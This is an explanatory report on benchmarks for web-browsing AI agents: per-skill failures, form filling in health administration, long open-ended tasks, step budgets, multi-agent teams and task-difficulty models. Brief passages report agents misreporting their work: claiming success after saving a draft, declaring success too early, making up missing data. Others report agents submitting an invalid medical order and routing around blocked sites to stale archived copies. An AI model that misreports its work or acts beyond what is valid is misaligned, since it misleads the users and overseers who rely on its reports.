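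The strongest of the six models, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 95.2% of the tasks with Browser Use and 85.4% from screenshots alone. Guan and colleagues then wrote 912 new tasks that focus on the difficult components. Claude Opus 4.6, which they tested only on this set, completed 65.4% from screenshots. Newer models would probably do better, and the tested models might too in their makers' own harnesses, which Guan and colleagues didn't use. Even when agents succeeded, they took more than three times as long as the person did.

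### Practicing basic skills

A weakness at dragging matters only if tasks involve dragging. Pham-Dinh and colleagues had a language model label the skills needed for 15,700 tasks from four established benchmarks, including WebArena and WebVoyager. Only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging, and none involved uploading a file or editing a spreadsheet cell. An agent can therefore do well on those benchmarks without these skills, but the labels don't measure how often real users need them.

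To test such skills inside longer tasks, Pham-Dinh and colleagues built MiniWeb, a set of 65 linked imitation websites. Its 369 tasks combine 37 basic skills, such as filtering a list with a slider. To grade each skill in a task separately, either a program checks the record of requests sent to the website or a judge looks at the screenshots. The agent succeeds at a task only if it passes on every skill the task requires.

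In one task, the agent has to search a map site for coffee, set the minimum rating to 4.0 stars and open a certain café's page. Fara1.5-4B, a small agent, opened the right café but never set the rating. A test that checked only the last page would have counted this a success. The separate verdicts show that the agent could search and navigate but skipped the filter.

Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested ten small agents with freely available weights, and dragging was the weakest family of skills for all of them. Overall, the agents succeeded in 12.4% of dragging cases, compared with 38.0% for the next-weakest family. MiniWeb contains only 17 dragging cases (11 sliders and 6 signatures), so the figures for individual agents are very imprecise, but the pattern agrees with Guan and colleagues' results on a much larger set of components. In 72% of the dragging failures, the agent reached the correct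 slider or signature box but failed during the gesture or immediately afterward.

The study also measured how quickly errors add up. On average, the agents completed 62% of tasks that required a single skill. If each further skill is an independent chance to fail, a task with n skills should succeed with probability

0.62^n,

which gives 38% for two skills and 24% for three. The measured averages stayed within 3.8 percentage points of this formula at every length. For these agents, then, much of the difficulty of longer tasks comes from the number of things that can go wrong.

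This suggests that practicing each skill should improve whole tasks. Pham-Dinh and colleagues generated 3,128 short recordings for about four cents each, almost all showing a single skill done correctly, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on them. On 13 websites not used in training, its success rate on single-skill tasks rose from 55.3% to 80.3%, and it improved on every family of trained skills.

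The trained agent's success on complete tasks barely changed, and it got worse on three outside benchmarks. It tended to stop after one skill, as it had learned to do from the recordings. Pham-Dinh and colleagues then added a planner, the same model without the training. The planner divided the task into small instructions and passed them one at a time to the trained model, called the executor. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

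| Set-up | MiniWeb, unseen sites | WebArena-Lite | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, untrained | 38.7 | 27.1 | 45.5 | 17.9 |
| Single agent, trained on skills | 39.2 | 20.3 | 32.8 | 8.6 |
| Planner with untrained executor | 45.2 | 30.7 | 59.9 | 21.8 |
| Planner with executor trained on whole tasks | 47.8 | 34.2 | 62.1 | 23.2 |
| Planner with executor trained on skills | 58.1 | 36.4 | 65.5 | 33.9 |

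The last set-up beat the untrained single agent on all four benchmarks. Its lead over an executor trained on the same amount of whole-task data was clearly larger than chance only on Online-Mind2Web. So skill at single actions seems partly separate from the ability to combine them, at least in small models. Pham-Dinh and colleagues didn't test the leading commercial models, which may already combine skills well. They also say that dragging remains unsolved.

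### A form from the first page to the last

Forms require few unusual gestures but many correct entries. WorkArena's forms have between 1 and 26 fields, so even a small chance of a mistake in each field adds up on the longer ones.

A request for prior authorization, an insurer's approval before a treatment, shows where the errors come from. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests such work in a simulated patient-record system, two simulated insurers' websites and a simulated fax service. *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can’t Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes the steps. The agent opens the patient's chart, finds the diagnosis and procedure codes, and downloads the supporting documents. It then enters the details on the insurer's website, attaches the documents and submits the request. Finally, it returns to the chart and records the confirmation.

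**Carrying values to the form.** The agent may copy the wrong code or put the right one in the wrong field. A website can reject a code with too few digits, but it usually won't flag a valid code for the wrong diagnosis. The agent may also forget the code before reaching the form, because the chart may no longer be among the recent screenshots that the harness passes on. Bedi and colleagues gave their agents a place to write notes, but the agents often failed to record key details. Unlike a person, they rarely went back to the chart for a forgotten code, and they frequently ran out of steps.

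Some form fields appear or become compulsory only after a certain answer. In ServiceNow's form for reporting a technical problem, for example, setting the status to "Resolved" makes the "Resolution notes" field compulsory. Other fields are hidden behind tabs. An agent that plans all its entries from the first screenshot will miss these fields. The website will reject the form if a missed field is compulsory, but if the field is optional, it will accept the form and may not show that anything is missing.

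**Validation errors.** A website normally displays a message when it rejects an entry, but the message may be outside the part of the page in the screenshot, and the agent may keep clicking "Submit" without finding out why nothing happens. A message such as "Enter a valid date" also gives the required format but not the correct date, so an agent can clear the error by typing any plausible date, even if it is wrong.

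In a multi-page form, an agent has to keep its answers correct across pages. Changing an early answer can clear later ones, and on some websites the browser's "Back" button empties the form. An agent that doesn't recheck its answers may submit a form that is incomplete or outdated. A review page would show the current answers, but the agent still has to compare them with the original documents. Real websites can also time out and log a user out halfway through a form. Bedi and colleagues left out these time limits, along with CAPTCHAs and extra login checks, so their results probably understate this problem.

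**The final submission.** An agent can complete every field and never submit, or save a draft and report success. It can usually catch this error by checking for a confirmation number. A submission that should not have been made is harder to spot. Handler describes an order for a feeding pump that requires a recent evaluation of the patient. The document in the chart is more than six months old, so the order is invalid and the agent should stop and record the reason. Many agents continue, and some try to fax the incomplete paperwork. The fax service may well accept it, because the rule concerns the document's content.

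A web form mostly catches errors such as blank fields and badly formatted dates. It can miss a wrong but plausible value, or a wrong decision to submit. To check an agent's work, a user would have to compare the form with the source documents, because a confirmation page shows only that the website accepted the submission.

### Scores on office and health-administration software

WorkArena tests the early stages of this process under favorable conditions, since the user supplies every value. The agent still has to handle ServiceNow's hidden tabs, date pickers and text boxes that suggest completions. After the agent submits a form, a program looks up the new entry in the database and checks every value. In 2024, Drouin and colleagues found that agents showed promise on these tasks but were far from reliable enough to automate them.

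The longer workflows in WorkArena++ require the agent to gather the values too. In one, the agent reads a ticket to reorder low stock, finds the items running low on a chart, orders enough of each from a catalog and closes the ticket. If the agent misreads the chart, it places a valid order for the wrong quantity. Boisvert and colleagues found in 2024 that such workflows were a serious challenge for agents but reasonably easy for people. The leading models have changed completely since then, so neither result is strong evidence about current agents.

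HealthAdminBench provides more recent and more detailed evidence. Bedi and colleagues based the simulated systems on more than 100 hours of watching administrative staff, and wrote 135 tasks with practicing administrators. Sixty tasks concern prior authorization, 60 denied insurance claims, and 15 orders for medical equipment. The tasks contain 1,698 separately graded parts. An agent completes a task only if it gets every part right, because a small omission can invalidate a real request.

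The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in their makers' harnesses, and for Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness that Bedi and colleagues wrote. In all three cases, the model received only screenshots.

| Part of the work | Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's harness | GPT-5.4, OpenAI's harness | Claude Opus 4.6, Bedi and colleagues' harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 96.5% | 96.1% | 88.5% |
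| Transferring documents | 92.3% | 94.3% | 49.3% |
| Filling in forms | 88.9% | 84.9% | 23.4% |
| Writing notes for the record | 74.3% | 84.4% | 43.0% |
| Final actions, such as submitting | 70.7% | 66.2% | 40.5% |
| Applying medical or insurance knowledge | 61.3% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Whole tasks | 36.3% | 26.7% | 14.8% |

GPT-5.4 got 82.8% of the parts right but completed only 26.7% of the tasks. The tasks averaged 12.6 parts, so if errors were independent, it would have completed about 9% of them. The actual rate is higher, probably because errors cluster in certain tasks and some tasks have fewer parts.

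In their makers' harnesses, both agents did worse at the final actions than at filling in the form. The final actions include deciding what should happen to a refused claim as well as clicking the button. Bedi and colleagues also report that agents avoided downloading and uploading files, which Handler describes as one of the biggest problems. The problem seems to depend heavily on the harness, since both agents transferred documents correctly more than 90% of the time in their makers' harnesses.

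Scores have since risen. In mid-November 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shared the top score on Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*, completing 70 of the 135 tasks (51.9%). Steel.dev provides cloud browsers for agents. Anthropic used its own version of the benchmark, tested each model once, and gave the agents written guidance for each website. It warns that the results aren't directly comparable with the published ones. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the parts that need a judge, including those in its own attempts. With 135 tasks, the margin of error is about 8 points. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 covers two other healthcare benchmarks but not this one.

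An agent that scores 52% may still be able to operate the forms in the tasks it fails. According to Steel.dev, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same 51.9% in Bedi and colleagues' harness when it received the accessibility tree instead of screenshots. Agents in that harness completed more than 90% of tasks when the prompt spelled out the steps for each one, so much of what they lacked was knowledge of the procedure. An office whose staff can write down the steps would benefit, although Bedi and colleagues supplied a tidier page structure than real insurers' websites do.

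Training can supply some of the same knowledge. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, a model with freely available weights, on 100 of the tasks and tested it on the other 35. It completed 40% of them, 23 points more than before training and over 14 points more than the best commercial model tested. With 35 tasks, the margin of error on that 40% is about 16 points. The training and test tasks used the same four simulated systems, so the gain may be smaller on an insurer's website the model has never seen.

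## What does open-ended exploration demand?

Agents did far better on the health-administration tasks when the prompt spelled out the steps. But for many requests, nobody can write the steps in advance because they depend on what the agent finds. In one task from Odysseys, the benchmark of long tasks on live websites, a user who may need knee surgery wants a spreadsheet of exactly ten surgeons in New York City whose own profile pages mention ligament or meniscus repair. The agent must also leave all ten profile pages open in tabs and add a short summary of which hospitals appear most often.

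The request doesn't name hospitals or limit the number of surgeons to consider. The agent has to split the goal into parts itself, such as finding candidates, checking each profile, filling in the spreadsheet and counting the hospitals. It also has to order these steps, since it can't count the hospitals correctly until the list is complete.

The agent must then remember its findings as it moves between sites, even after the first profiles have dropped out of the recent screenshots. In their WebGym experiments, Bai and colleagues found that an explicit memory was essential for such long tasks. In *Webwright*, Lu, Xu and colleagues limit the length of the agent's history by summarizing it every 20 steps.

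Open-ended exploration requires an agent to decide when to stop, because a search has no clear endpoint like a form's "Submit" button. An agent that stops at eight surgeons fails the task, but one that keeps looking for better surgeons may never write the summary. GPT-5.4 stopped after researching ten surgeons, pasted the whole table into the spreadsheet in a single action, and met all six of the grader's requirements in 93 steps.

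### One hidden answer or many requirements

Some exploration benchmarks, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, are hard because the answers are difficult to find. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, each with a short answer that is easy to check. An invented question of this type might ask which choir was founded by a dentist, sang at the opening of a bridge in the 1990s and later recorded an album in a disused mine. An agent may have to read hundreds of pages to find the choir, but it can then check the three clues quickly and stop if they all fit.

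The best systems now answer most of these questions. In mid-November 2026, Steel.dev listed GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra at 92.2%, GPT-6 Astra at 91.5% and Kimi K3 at 91.2%. The margin of error is about 1.5 points, so the order of the three could be due to chance.

BrowseComp doesn't test much of what a person does in a browser. As Jang and colleagues point out, a system can work through text or a programming interface instead of clicking through pages, and the grader looks only at the final answer. A score of 92% is good evidence that a system can track down obscure facts, but weak evidence that it can filter a list of hotels or keep ten tabs organized.

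Odysseys consists of tasks like the surgeon task, which is hard because the agent has to meet many requirements in one attempt, though no single fact is hard to find. The user would notice if any requirement were missed. No single clue confirms that the work is complete, so the agent has to track what remains.

### From browsing histories to 200 tasks

Jang and colleagues started from what people had done online. They recruited 248 people in the US and UK, who installed a program that read their Chrome browsing history. Chrome can group visited pages into "journeys", each roughly one activity. For each journey, the participants picked the page that represented success, described the task as they would put it to an AI tool, and said whether they would want to automate it and whether it was feasible. This produced 2,380 labeled journeys.

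A language model compared each label with the pages visited and judged 71.8% of the labels inaccurate. Some participants had described what they hoped to do, such as finding a good laptop, when their history showed only one product page. The model wrote corrected labels, and the researchers then reviewed every journey by hand. They removed tasks that were infeasible, needed a login or were otherwise of low quality, which left 696 tasks.

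These journeys were mostly short and confined to one site, so Jang and colleagues combined them. They used software to group journeys with similar labels and to link groups on related subjects. For each new task, they drew 12 to 24 journeys from linked groups and had GPT-5.4 choose some and arrange them into a single errand with a common purpose. The kitchen task, with its recipe, pot and dishwasher video, is typical. This method produced 90 tasks.

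The researchers wrote another 30 tasks based on their own needs. For each of the remaining 80, GPT-5.4 expanded a single journey into a much larger project. For example, a search for the price at one New York bagel shop could become a comparison of several popular shops. The model produced 567 usable candidates, and the researchers chose 80, all of them hard.

GPT-5.4 also rewrote the requests to sound like messages from a user, with specific sites, price limits and instructions to leave certain pages open. The requests average 272 words. The tasks therefore take their subjects from real browsing, but mostly not their length or wording. The browsing histories can't show how often people would give an agent a job this large in one message.

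Jang and colleagues also designed the tasks to avoid serious consequences. Agents search, compare, fill carts and create documents, but they never have to complete a purchase or submit a form.

### Grading a long task

Each task has a rubric of 3 to 12 requirements, with an average of 6.1 per task and a total of 1,225 across all tasks. Every requirement comes with a note on how to verify it. One requirement in the banana bread task is that the agent extracts and compares the ingredients and methods of all ten recipes. The judge, a small Gemini model, evaluates one requirement at a time. It receives the agent's actions and all the screenshots, and returns "success" or "failure". If a CAPTCHA stopped the agent from meeting a requirement, the judge must mark that requirement as failed.

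Jang and colleagues report an average rubric score, which is the mean share of requirements an agent meets per task, and a perfect rate, which is the share of tasks on which it meets every requirement. An agent that meets five of a task's six requirements gets a rubric score of 83% for that task but no credit toward the perfect rate.

To check the judge, people graded 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 against the same rubrics. Jang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

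κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases in which two graders agree and p_e is the share in which they would agree by luck. On whether an attempt was perfect, the judge agreed with people 92.6% of the time. The reported kappa of 0.849 implies that luck alone would have produced about 51% agreement, since (0.926 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) is about 0.85. On single requirements, kappa was 0.788. The judge from Online-Mind2Web, which gives one verdict on the whole attempt, agreed with people 75.2% of the time, for a kappa of 0.508.

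The comparison favors the rubric judge because the people filled in the same checklist. It is good evidence that the judge applies the checklist much as a person would, but it doesn't test whether the checklist covers everything the user cares about. All 120 attempts came from one agent. There are exactly 120 tasks besides the 80 expanded ones, so the check may have used only those 120 and left out most of the hard tier.

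### Scores with 100 steps

Jang and colleagues gave each agent up to 100 steps, where a step is one response from the model and can contain several actions. The table shows the perfect rate in each tier and the average rubric score for five of the eight models.

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All tasks | Average rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 68.9% |
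| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3.5-VL-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 22.2% | 19.6% | 1.8% | 10.5% | 38.4% |

Opus 4.6 completed all but one of the easy tasks but only 12 of the 109 hard ones. Since more than half of the benchmark's tasks are hard, the overall completion rate depends heavily on them.

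Opus 4.6 met an average of 53.2% of the requirements on hard-tier tasks, although its score on that tier looks like near-total failure. Its attempts that earned partial credit lasted 97.4 steps on average, and it reached the 100-step limit on 39% of all tasks, so the harness cut off many of its failed attempts.

### What another 100 steps changed

A step limit mixes two kinds of failure. Let T be the number of steps that an agent would need to complete a task if nobody stopped it, and let T be infinite if it would never succeed. With a budget of B steps, the share of tasks it fails is

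P(T > B) = P(B < T < ∞) + P(T = ∞).

The first term on the right covers tasks the agent had no time to finish, and the second covers tasks it can't do. A benchmark run with a single budget measures only their sum. Raising the budget shrinks the first term but not the second.

Jang and colleagues ran this experiment with Opus 4.6 on all 200 tasks:

| Steps allowed | Perfect rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 44.5% |
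| 120 | 50.5% |
| 150 | 59.5% |
| 180 | 67.0% |
| 200 | 76.5% |

They also give the gain as a rise from 86 tasks to 153. The 153 is correct, but 86 of 200 is 43.0%, not 44.5%. The scores by tier correspond to 44 easy, 33 medium and 12 hard tasks, a total of 89, which is 44.5%. The gain is therefore 64 tasks.

The curve was still rising at the 200-step limit. Opus 4.6 gained about 3 points for every 10 extra steps between 100 and 150, and nearly 5 for every 10 between 180 and 200. It used all 200 steps on 29 tasks. Jang and colleagues calculate that if all 29 attempts had eventually succeeded, the perfect rate would have reached 86.0%, or 172 tasks. Adding 29 to the 153 successes would give 182, so their figure fits only if 10 of the 29 had already met every requirement when the steps ran out.

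These numbers allow a rough breakdown of the 111 tasks that Opus 4.6 failed with 100 steps:

| What happened with 200 steps | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Completed | 64 |
| Still unfinished at step 200 | 19 |
| Ended without success before the limit | 28 |

Lack of time accounts for more than half of the original failures, and perhaps three-quarters. These figures are approximate because an agent can fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next by luck.

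Qwen-3.5-VL-9B, a much smaller model, gained nothing from the longer budget. Of the 76 hard tasks compared, it had completed one by step 100 and no more by step 200, while Opus 4.6 went from about 8 to 49. Only eight of Qwen's attempts reached the 200-step limit. The others ended earlier, usually without success, so an unlimited budget could have raised its total to nine at most. Jang and colleagues saw it jump between tabs without completing any part of the task.

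Both models score poorly on these 76 tasks when limited to 100 steps, and their scores are only about 9 points apart. The gap grows to 63 points with 200 steps. Opus 4.6 mostly needed more steps, but a developer who saw only the 100-step result might conclude that both models need better reasoning.

For a user, though, running out of time is a real failure. A 100-step attempt by Opus 4.6 takes about 30 minutes and costs about $2.50, and Jang and colleagues think even 30 minutes is far longer than people would wait. At the same rate, 200 steps would take an hour and cost $5.

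### Failures that more time doesn't fix

Most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 still failed with 200 steps fall into three groups. In the largest, the agent collects information but never produces the result. When asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York, it spent 140 steps comparing one hotel chain's rates for every weekend in May. It filtered a list of Yankees home games but didn't open the pages with the prices, and it ran out of steps without writing the plan.

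The second group is shortcuts that go wrong. In a task about clinical trials, the agent had opened seven or eight useful pages when it switched to downloading the data with a program. It left the document the user had asked for empty and met none of the seven requirements.

Other tasks require repeating the same work for many items. In a survey of the academic job market, the agent spent about 175 steps on Indiana University's graduate program and never got to comparing programs. The attempt formally ran out of time, but at that pace a few hundred more steps would have covered only one or two more universities. The agent needed to spend less effort on each item, so it isn't always clear whether an agent failed for lack of time or lack of ability.

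GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. With 100 steps, it met no requirements on seven tasks. In four of these, it wrote a long, sensible plan and then stopped after a few steps, in some cases before using the browser. Lu and colleagues saw a similar problem in their harness, where the model often reported success too early. They now require it to rerun its final program from scratch and check the result before it can finish. *OSWorld2.0*, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, likewise attributes many failures to agents that lose track of constraints and skip verification.

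Some failures have little to do with the agent. In *Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026) sorted the imperfect attempts of three teams of agents on Odysseys. A CAPTCHA or other bot defense blocked the agents in 25% of these attempts, and the site was unreachable in 10%. In another 29%, the agents didn't follow instructions, such as by saving a file locally when the user wanted an online spreadsheet. They stopped too early in 15% and made up data they couldn't find in 6%.

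When a page is blank or blocked, an agent has to decide whether another way of getting the information is good enough. GPT-5.4 opened the source code of a shoe shop's blank product page and found that the right size was in stock. When two yoga studios' websites blocked Opus 4.6, it retrieved copies from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Jang and colleagues count this as a success, but the copies dated from June 2024, so the class schedules may well have been out of date.

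### Measuring score per step

Because waiting time matters, Jang and colleagues also report trajectory efficiency. For N tasks, it is

(1/N) Σ (s_i / n_i),

where s_i is the share of requirements met on task i and n_i is the number of steps taken.

Suppose an agent attempts two tasks. On the first, it meets all six requirements in 50 steps, which gives 1/50, or 2%. On the second, it meets three of six in 100 steps, which gives 0.5/100, or 0.5%. Its efficiency is the average of the two, 1.25%. GPT-5.4 had the highest efficiency of the models tested, at 1.15%, and Opus 4.6 reached 1.06%. With the 200-step budget, Opus 4.6 scored 1.08%, so the longer attempts were about as productive per step as the shorter ones.

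The efficiency measure can reward giving up. An agent that meets one of six requirements in five steps and then quits scores 3.3%, more than an agent that finishes the whole task in 50 steps. GPT-5.4 mini scored 1.12% on efficiency, ahead of Opus 4.6, although it completed only 10.5% of the tasks. Efficiency is therefore useful mainly for comparing agents with similar perfect rates.

Models also differ in how many actions they perform per step. GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 and once performed 24, while Opus 4.6 always performed one. GPT-5.4 averaged fewer steps per task than Opus 4.6 (64.4 versus 81.3) but probably carried out more clicks and keystrokes. Fewer steps still save time because the user waits for fewer model responses.

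### Dividing the work among several agents

If agents fail because they lose track of a large task, it may help to have one model plan the work and others carry it out. Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) built such a system in *Multi-Agent Computer Use*. A manager model splits the task into subtasks and records which ones depend on others. Up to four agents then work in parallel, each with its own browser. As results come in, the manager can add, change or cancel subtasks. On Odysseys, the first plan had six subtasks on average, and the manager revised it during 74.5% of the tasks.

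The agents in this test were all copies of Qwen3.6-27B, with Opus 4.6 as their manager. Working alone, Qwen completed 8.5% of the tasks. The team completed 34.0%, and the median time fell from 162 minutes to 110. The completion rate rose from 22.2% to 82.2% on easy tasks, from 11.1% to 46.7% on medium tasks, and from 1.8% to 9.2% on hard tasks.

The stronger manager contributed little to this gain, since the team still completed 32.0% when Qwen3.6-27B managed copies of itself. The model evidently had much of the necessary ability but couldn't use it well in one long attempt.

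Dividing browser work among agents is harder than dividing written research, because agents can copy text and files to each other but can't merge two running browsers. Many Odysseys tasks end with several pages open, and those pages may be on different machines. In a task about a camper van tour of Iceland, Zhang and colleagues observed Koh and colleagues' system keep the machine with the campground pages and discard the one with the finished route map, so an agent had to rebuild the map.

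Zhang and colleagues therefore keep one browser for the main line of work and pass it from each agent to the next. Other agents work alongside and hand over only text or files. With Qwen3.7-Plus, a stronger model, this arrangement completed 67.0% of the tasks, compared with 55.0% for a single agent and 50.5% for Koh and colleagues' method. A poorly matched division of labor may therefore be no better than using a single agent. Zhang and colleagues' arrangement scored slightly higher on the hard tier (65.1%) than on the medium tier (60.9%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

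Part of the advantage probably comes from extra steps. The single agent could take up to 100 steps and used 74 on average, while each team member could take up to 60 and the team used 170 in total. In a smaller test of 45 tasks, Zhang and colleagues removed the parallel agents and had the others work one after another in the same browser. This version completed 71.1% of the tasks, close to the full team's 73.3% and above the single agent's 62.2%. These differences are uncertain with so few tasks, but they suggest that working in parallel matters less than having short assignments and more steps in total.

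### Results since April 2026

Steel.dev's leaderboards don't include Odysseys. The benchmark's website gives 44.5% as the best model's score, but several later publications report higher scores. The table shows how much the results depend on the set-up.

| Model | Set-up | Perfect rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | One agent, 200 steps | 76.5% | Jang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Team with one main browser | 67.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
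| GPT-5.4 mini | Team with one main browser | 64.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | One agent writing programs, 100 steps | 60.1% | Lu and colleagues |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | One agent, 100 steps | 55.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini | One agent, 100 steps | 42.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | One agent, 100 steps | 33.5% | Jang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 mini | One agent, 100 steps | 10.5% | Jang and colleagues |

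Lu and colleagues nearly doubled GPT-5.4's score by having it write programs that control the browser, so a single step could fill in a whole form or open several browser sessions.

In December 2026, *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* reported the most recent result, a 46.0% perfect rate on Odysseys for the largest version of the web agent, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, built the model on Qwen3.5 and first trained it on recorded browsing sessions, drawn from a collection of about 34,000 that includes tasks spanning several websites. Further training on live websites, where a judge assessed whether each attempt had succeeded, raised the perfect rate from 37.8% to its final level.

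Ai2 places MolmoWeb 2 ahead of Opus 4.6, which scored 44.5%. With 200 tasks, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the two scores are effectively tied. The comparison also uses Opus 4.6's score with 100 steps, and the model reached 76.5% with 200 steps.

Even scores for the same model with the same number of steps can differ widely. GPT-5.4 mini, working alone with 100 steps, completed 10.5% of the tasks in Jang and colleagues' test and 42.0% in Zhang and colleagues'. For Qwen3.6-27B, also working alone, Koh and colleagues measured 8.5% and Zhang and colleagues measured 24.0%. Zhang and colleagues had the judge grade all of a task's requirements at once instead of one at a time, and ran the agents in their own harness. An improvement is therefore much easier to trust when the same researchers measured both scores.

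## Do the difficulty labels predict where agents fail?

Human graders have scored agents by tier on Online-Mind2Web since 2025, which makes it a good benchmark for checking difficulty labels. At first, a task's tier predicted fairly well whether an agent would fail. By mid-2026, the best agents completed nearly all tasks in all three tiers, and their few failures had little to do with task length.

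### Six agents in 2025

Xue and colleagues ran six agents on all 300 tasks. Each agent started on the task's website and was instructed not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every attempt, and a third settled any disagreement. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from the easy tier to the medium tier, and by another 15.4 points from medium to hard. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks, and Operator completed 83.1%. Newer systems have replaced all six agents, so their scores are now useful mainly for testing the labels.

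Steel.dev lists Claude Computer Use 3.7's scores as 90.4% on easy tasks, 49.0% on medium ones and 32.4% on hard ones. It therefore failed 8 easy tasks, 73 medium ones and 50 hard ones. An easy label reliably predicted success, but the agent failed about half of the medium tasks. If someone picks at random one task that the agent completed and one that it failed, the failed task has the harder label about 57% of the time, the same label 31% and an easier label 11%. Choosing the task with the harder label, and guessing when the labels match, would therefore identify the failed task 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing alone.

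Xue and colleagues also sorted Operator's errors by type. Filtering and sorting errors, in which the agent set a wrong filter or left out a required one, made up 57.7% of the total. Another 19.6% were navigation errors. The rest included skipped steps, such as not clicking "Submit", and misunderstood goals. Operator often overlooked a price or date limit, or set the wrong range.

One task on the benchmark, which Steel.dev quotes, is to find full-time legal jobs in San Diego County that pay at least $4,000 a month. An agent that leaves out the salary filter still gets a list of real legal jobs, and nothing on the page looks wrong. Longer tasks probably have more such conditions, which may partly explain why reference length predicted failure.

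Operator also took more steps than a person, averaging 2.6 times the reference length on the tasks it completed, and it spent up to 44 minutes on difficult tasks. Most other agents took about as many steps as a person, but they tended to commit to one approach and get stuck if it failed. For Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use, failed attempts were nearly twice as long as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-ups.

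### One probability for every step

The simplest explanation for the falling scores is that every step carries the same risk. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, it completes a task of n steps with probability

P(success) = p^n.

Agent-E, an open-source agent that ran on GPT-4o in this test, completed 49.4% of easy tasks, 26.6% of medium ones and 6.8% of hard ones. Each tier covers a range of lengths, so this estimate uses typical lengths of 4, 8 and 14 steps. If every step is equally likely to succeed, independently of the others, the easy score implies a success rate of about 84% per step. The predicted score is then 0.494^2, or 24%, for medium tasks, which are twice as long as easy ones, and 0.494^3.5, or 8%, for hard tasks, which are 3.5 times as long. Both predictions are within about two points of the actual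 scores.

The table repeats the calculation for all six agents. Operator's medium and hard scores follow from its total and the six-agent averages.

| Agent | Easy, actual | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Hard, predicted | Hard, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 49.4% | 24% | 26.6% | 8% | 6.8% |
| Browser Use | 55.4% | 31% | 26.6% | 13% | 8.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.6% | 32% | 20.3% | 14% | 14.9% |
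| SeeAct | 60.2% | 36% | 25.2% | 17% | 8.1% |
| Operator | 83.1% | 69% | 58.0% | 52% | 43.2% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 82% | 49.0% | 70% | 32.4% |

The formula fits Agent-E best. For the other five agents, it predicts too high a score in the medium tier, and for Claude Computer Use 3.7 it is off by 33 points there and 38 in the hard tier. That agent's medium and hard scores are consistent with each other, however. Starting from 49.0% at 8 steps, the formula predicts 29% at 14 steps, close to the actual 32.4%. The mismatch is between the easy and medium tiers, perhaps because medium tasks require something that easy tasks don't.

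Even Agent-E's close fit is weak evidence, because the typical task lengths are guesses. If easy tasks typically take three steps instead of four, the predictions drop to 15% and 4%. The easy-tier score also has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the medium prediction could be anywhere from 15% to 36%.

A perfect fit wouldn't prove the explanation either, because the formula treats every error as final, and agents can correct mistakes. Operator regularly rechecked the task's requirements and fixed filters it had missed. An agent that gets 90% of steps right and repairs half of its errors does as well as one that gets 95% right and repairs none. Its success rate over ten steps is 60%, compared with 35% without repairs. A fitted p therefore combines accuracy with the ability to recover, so it isn't the share of correct clicks.

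Errors also cluster. An agent that can't operate one site's calendar will fail every task there that needs a date, even if it handles the rest of the site perfectly. Long tasks may differ from short ones in kind, too. If 51% of easy tasks, 73% of medium tasks and 93% of hard tasks required a filter, an agent that never clicked the wrong thing but couldn't use filters would get almost exactly Agent-E's scores.

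Which explanation is right matters to developers because the imaginary agent needs to learn one skill, while an agent with the same small risk of error at every step needs to become more reliable at everything. Tier scores alone can't show which problem an agent has. Independent errors described the small agents tested on MiniWeb reasonably well. More than half of Operator's errors fall in one category, which looks more like a missing skill.

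### Estimating difficulty from agents' results

Researchers can also estimate a task's difficulty from the record of which agents completed it. The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, places agents and tasks on one scale. An agent with ability θ completes a task of difficulty β with probability

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

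When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. It rises toward 100% as ability pulls ahead and falls toward zero as difficulty does.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of software-security tasks, applies this model to 250 tasks and current agents. On the task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the strongest group (which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra), 61% for a middle group and 42% for the weakest. If the median task has a difficulty of 0, these chances correspond to abilities of about 1.2, 0.4 and −0.3. The strongest group would then have about a 50% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 1.2, compared with about 32% and 18% for the other two. In the fitted model, 66 of the 250 tasks have a difficulty above the strongest agent's ability.

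This kind of estimate shows where agents failed but not why, so a broken task looks like an extremely hard one. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that the difficulty figure can reflect anything about a task that lowers scores, including a grader that is too strict or a flaw that makes the task impossible to complete.

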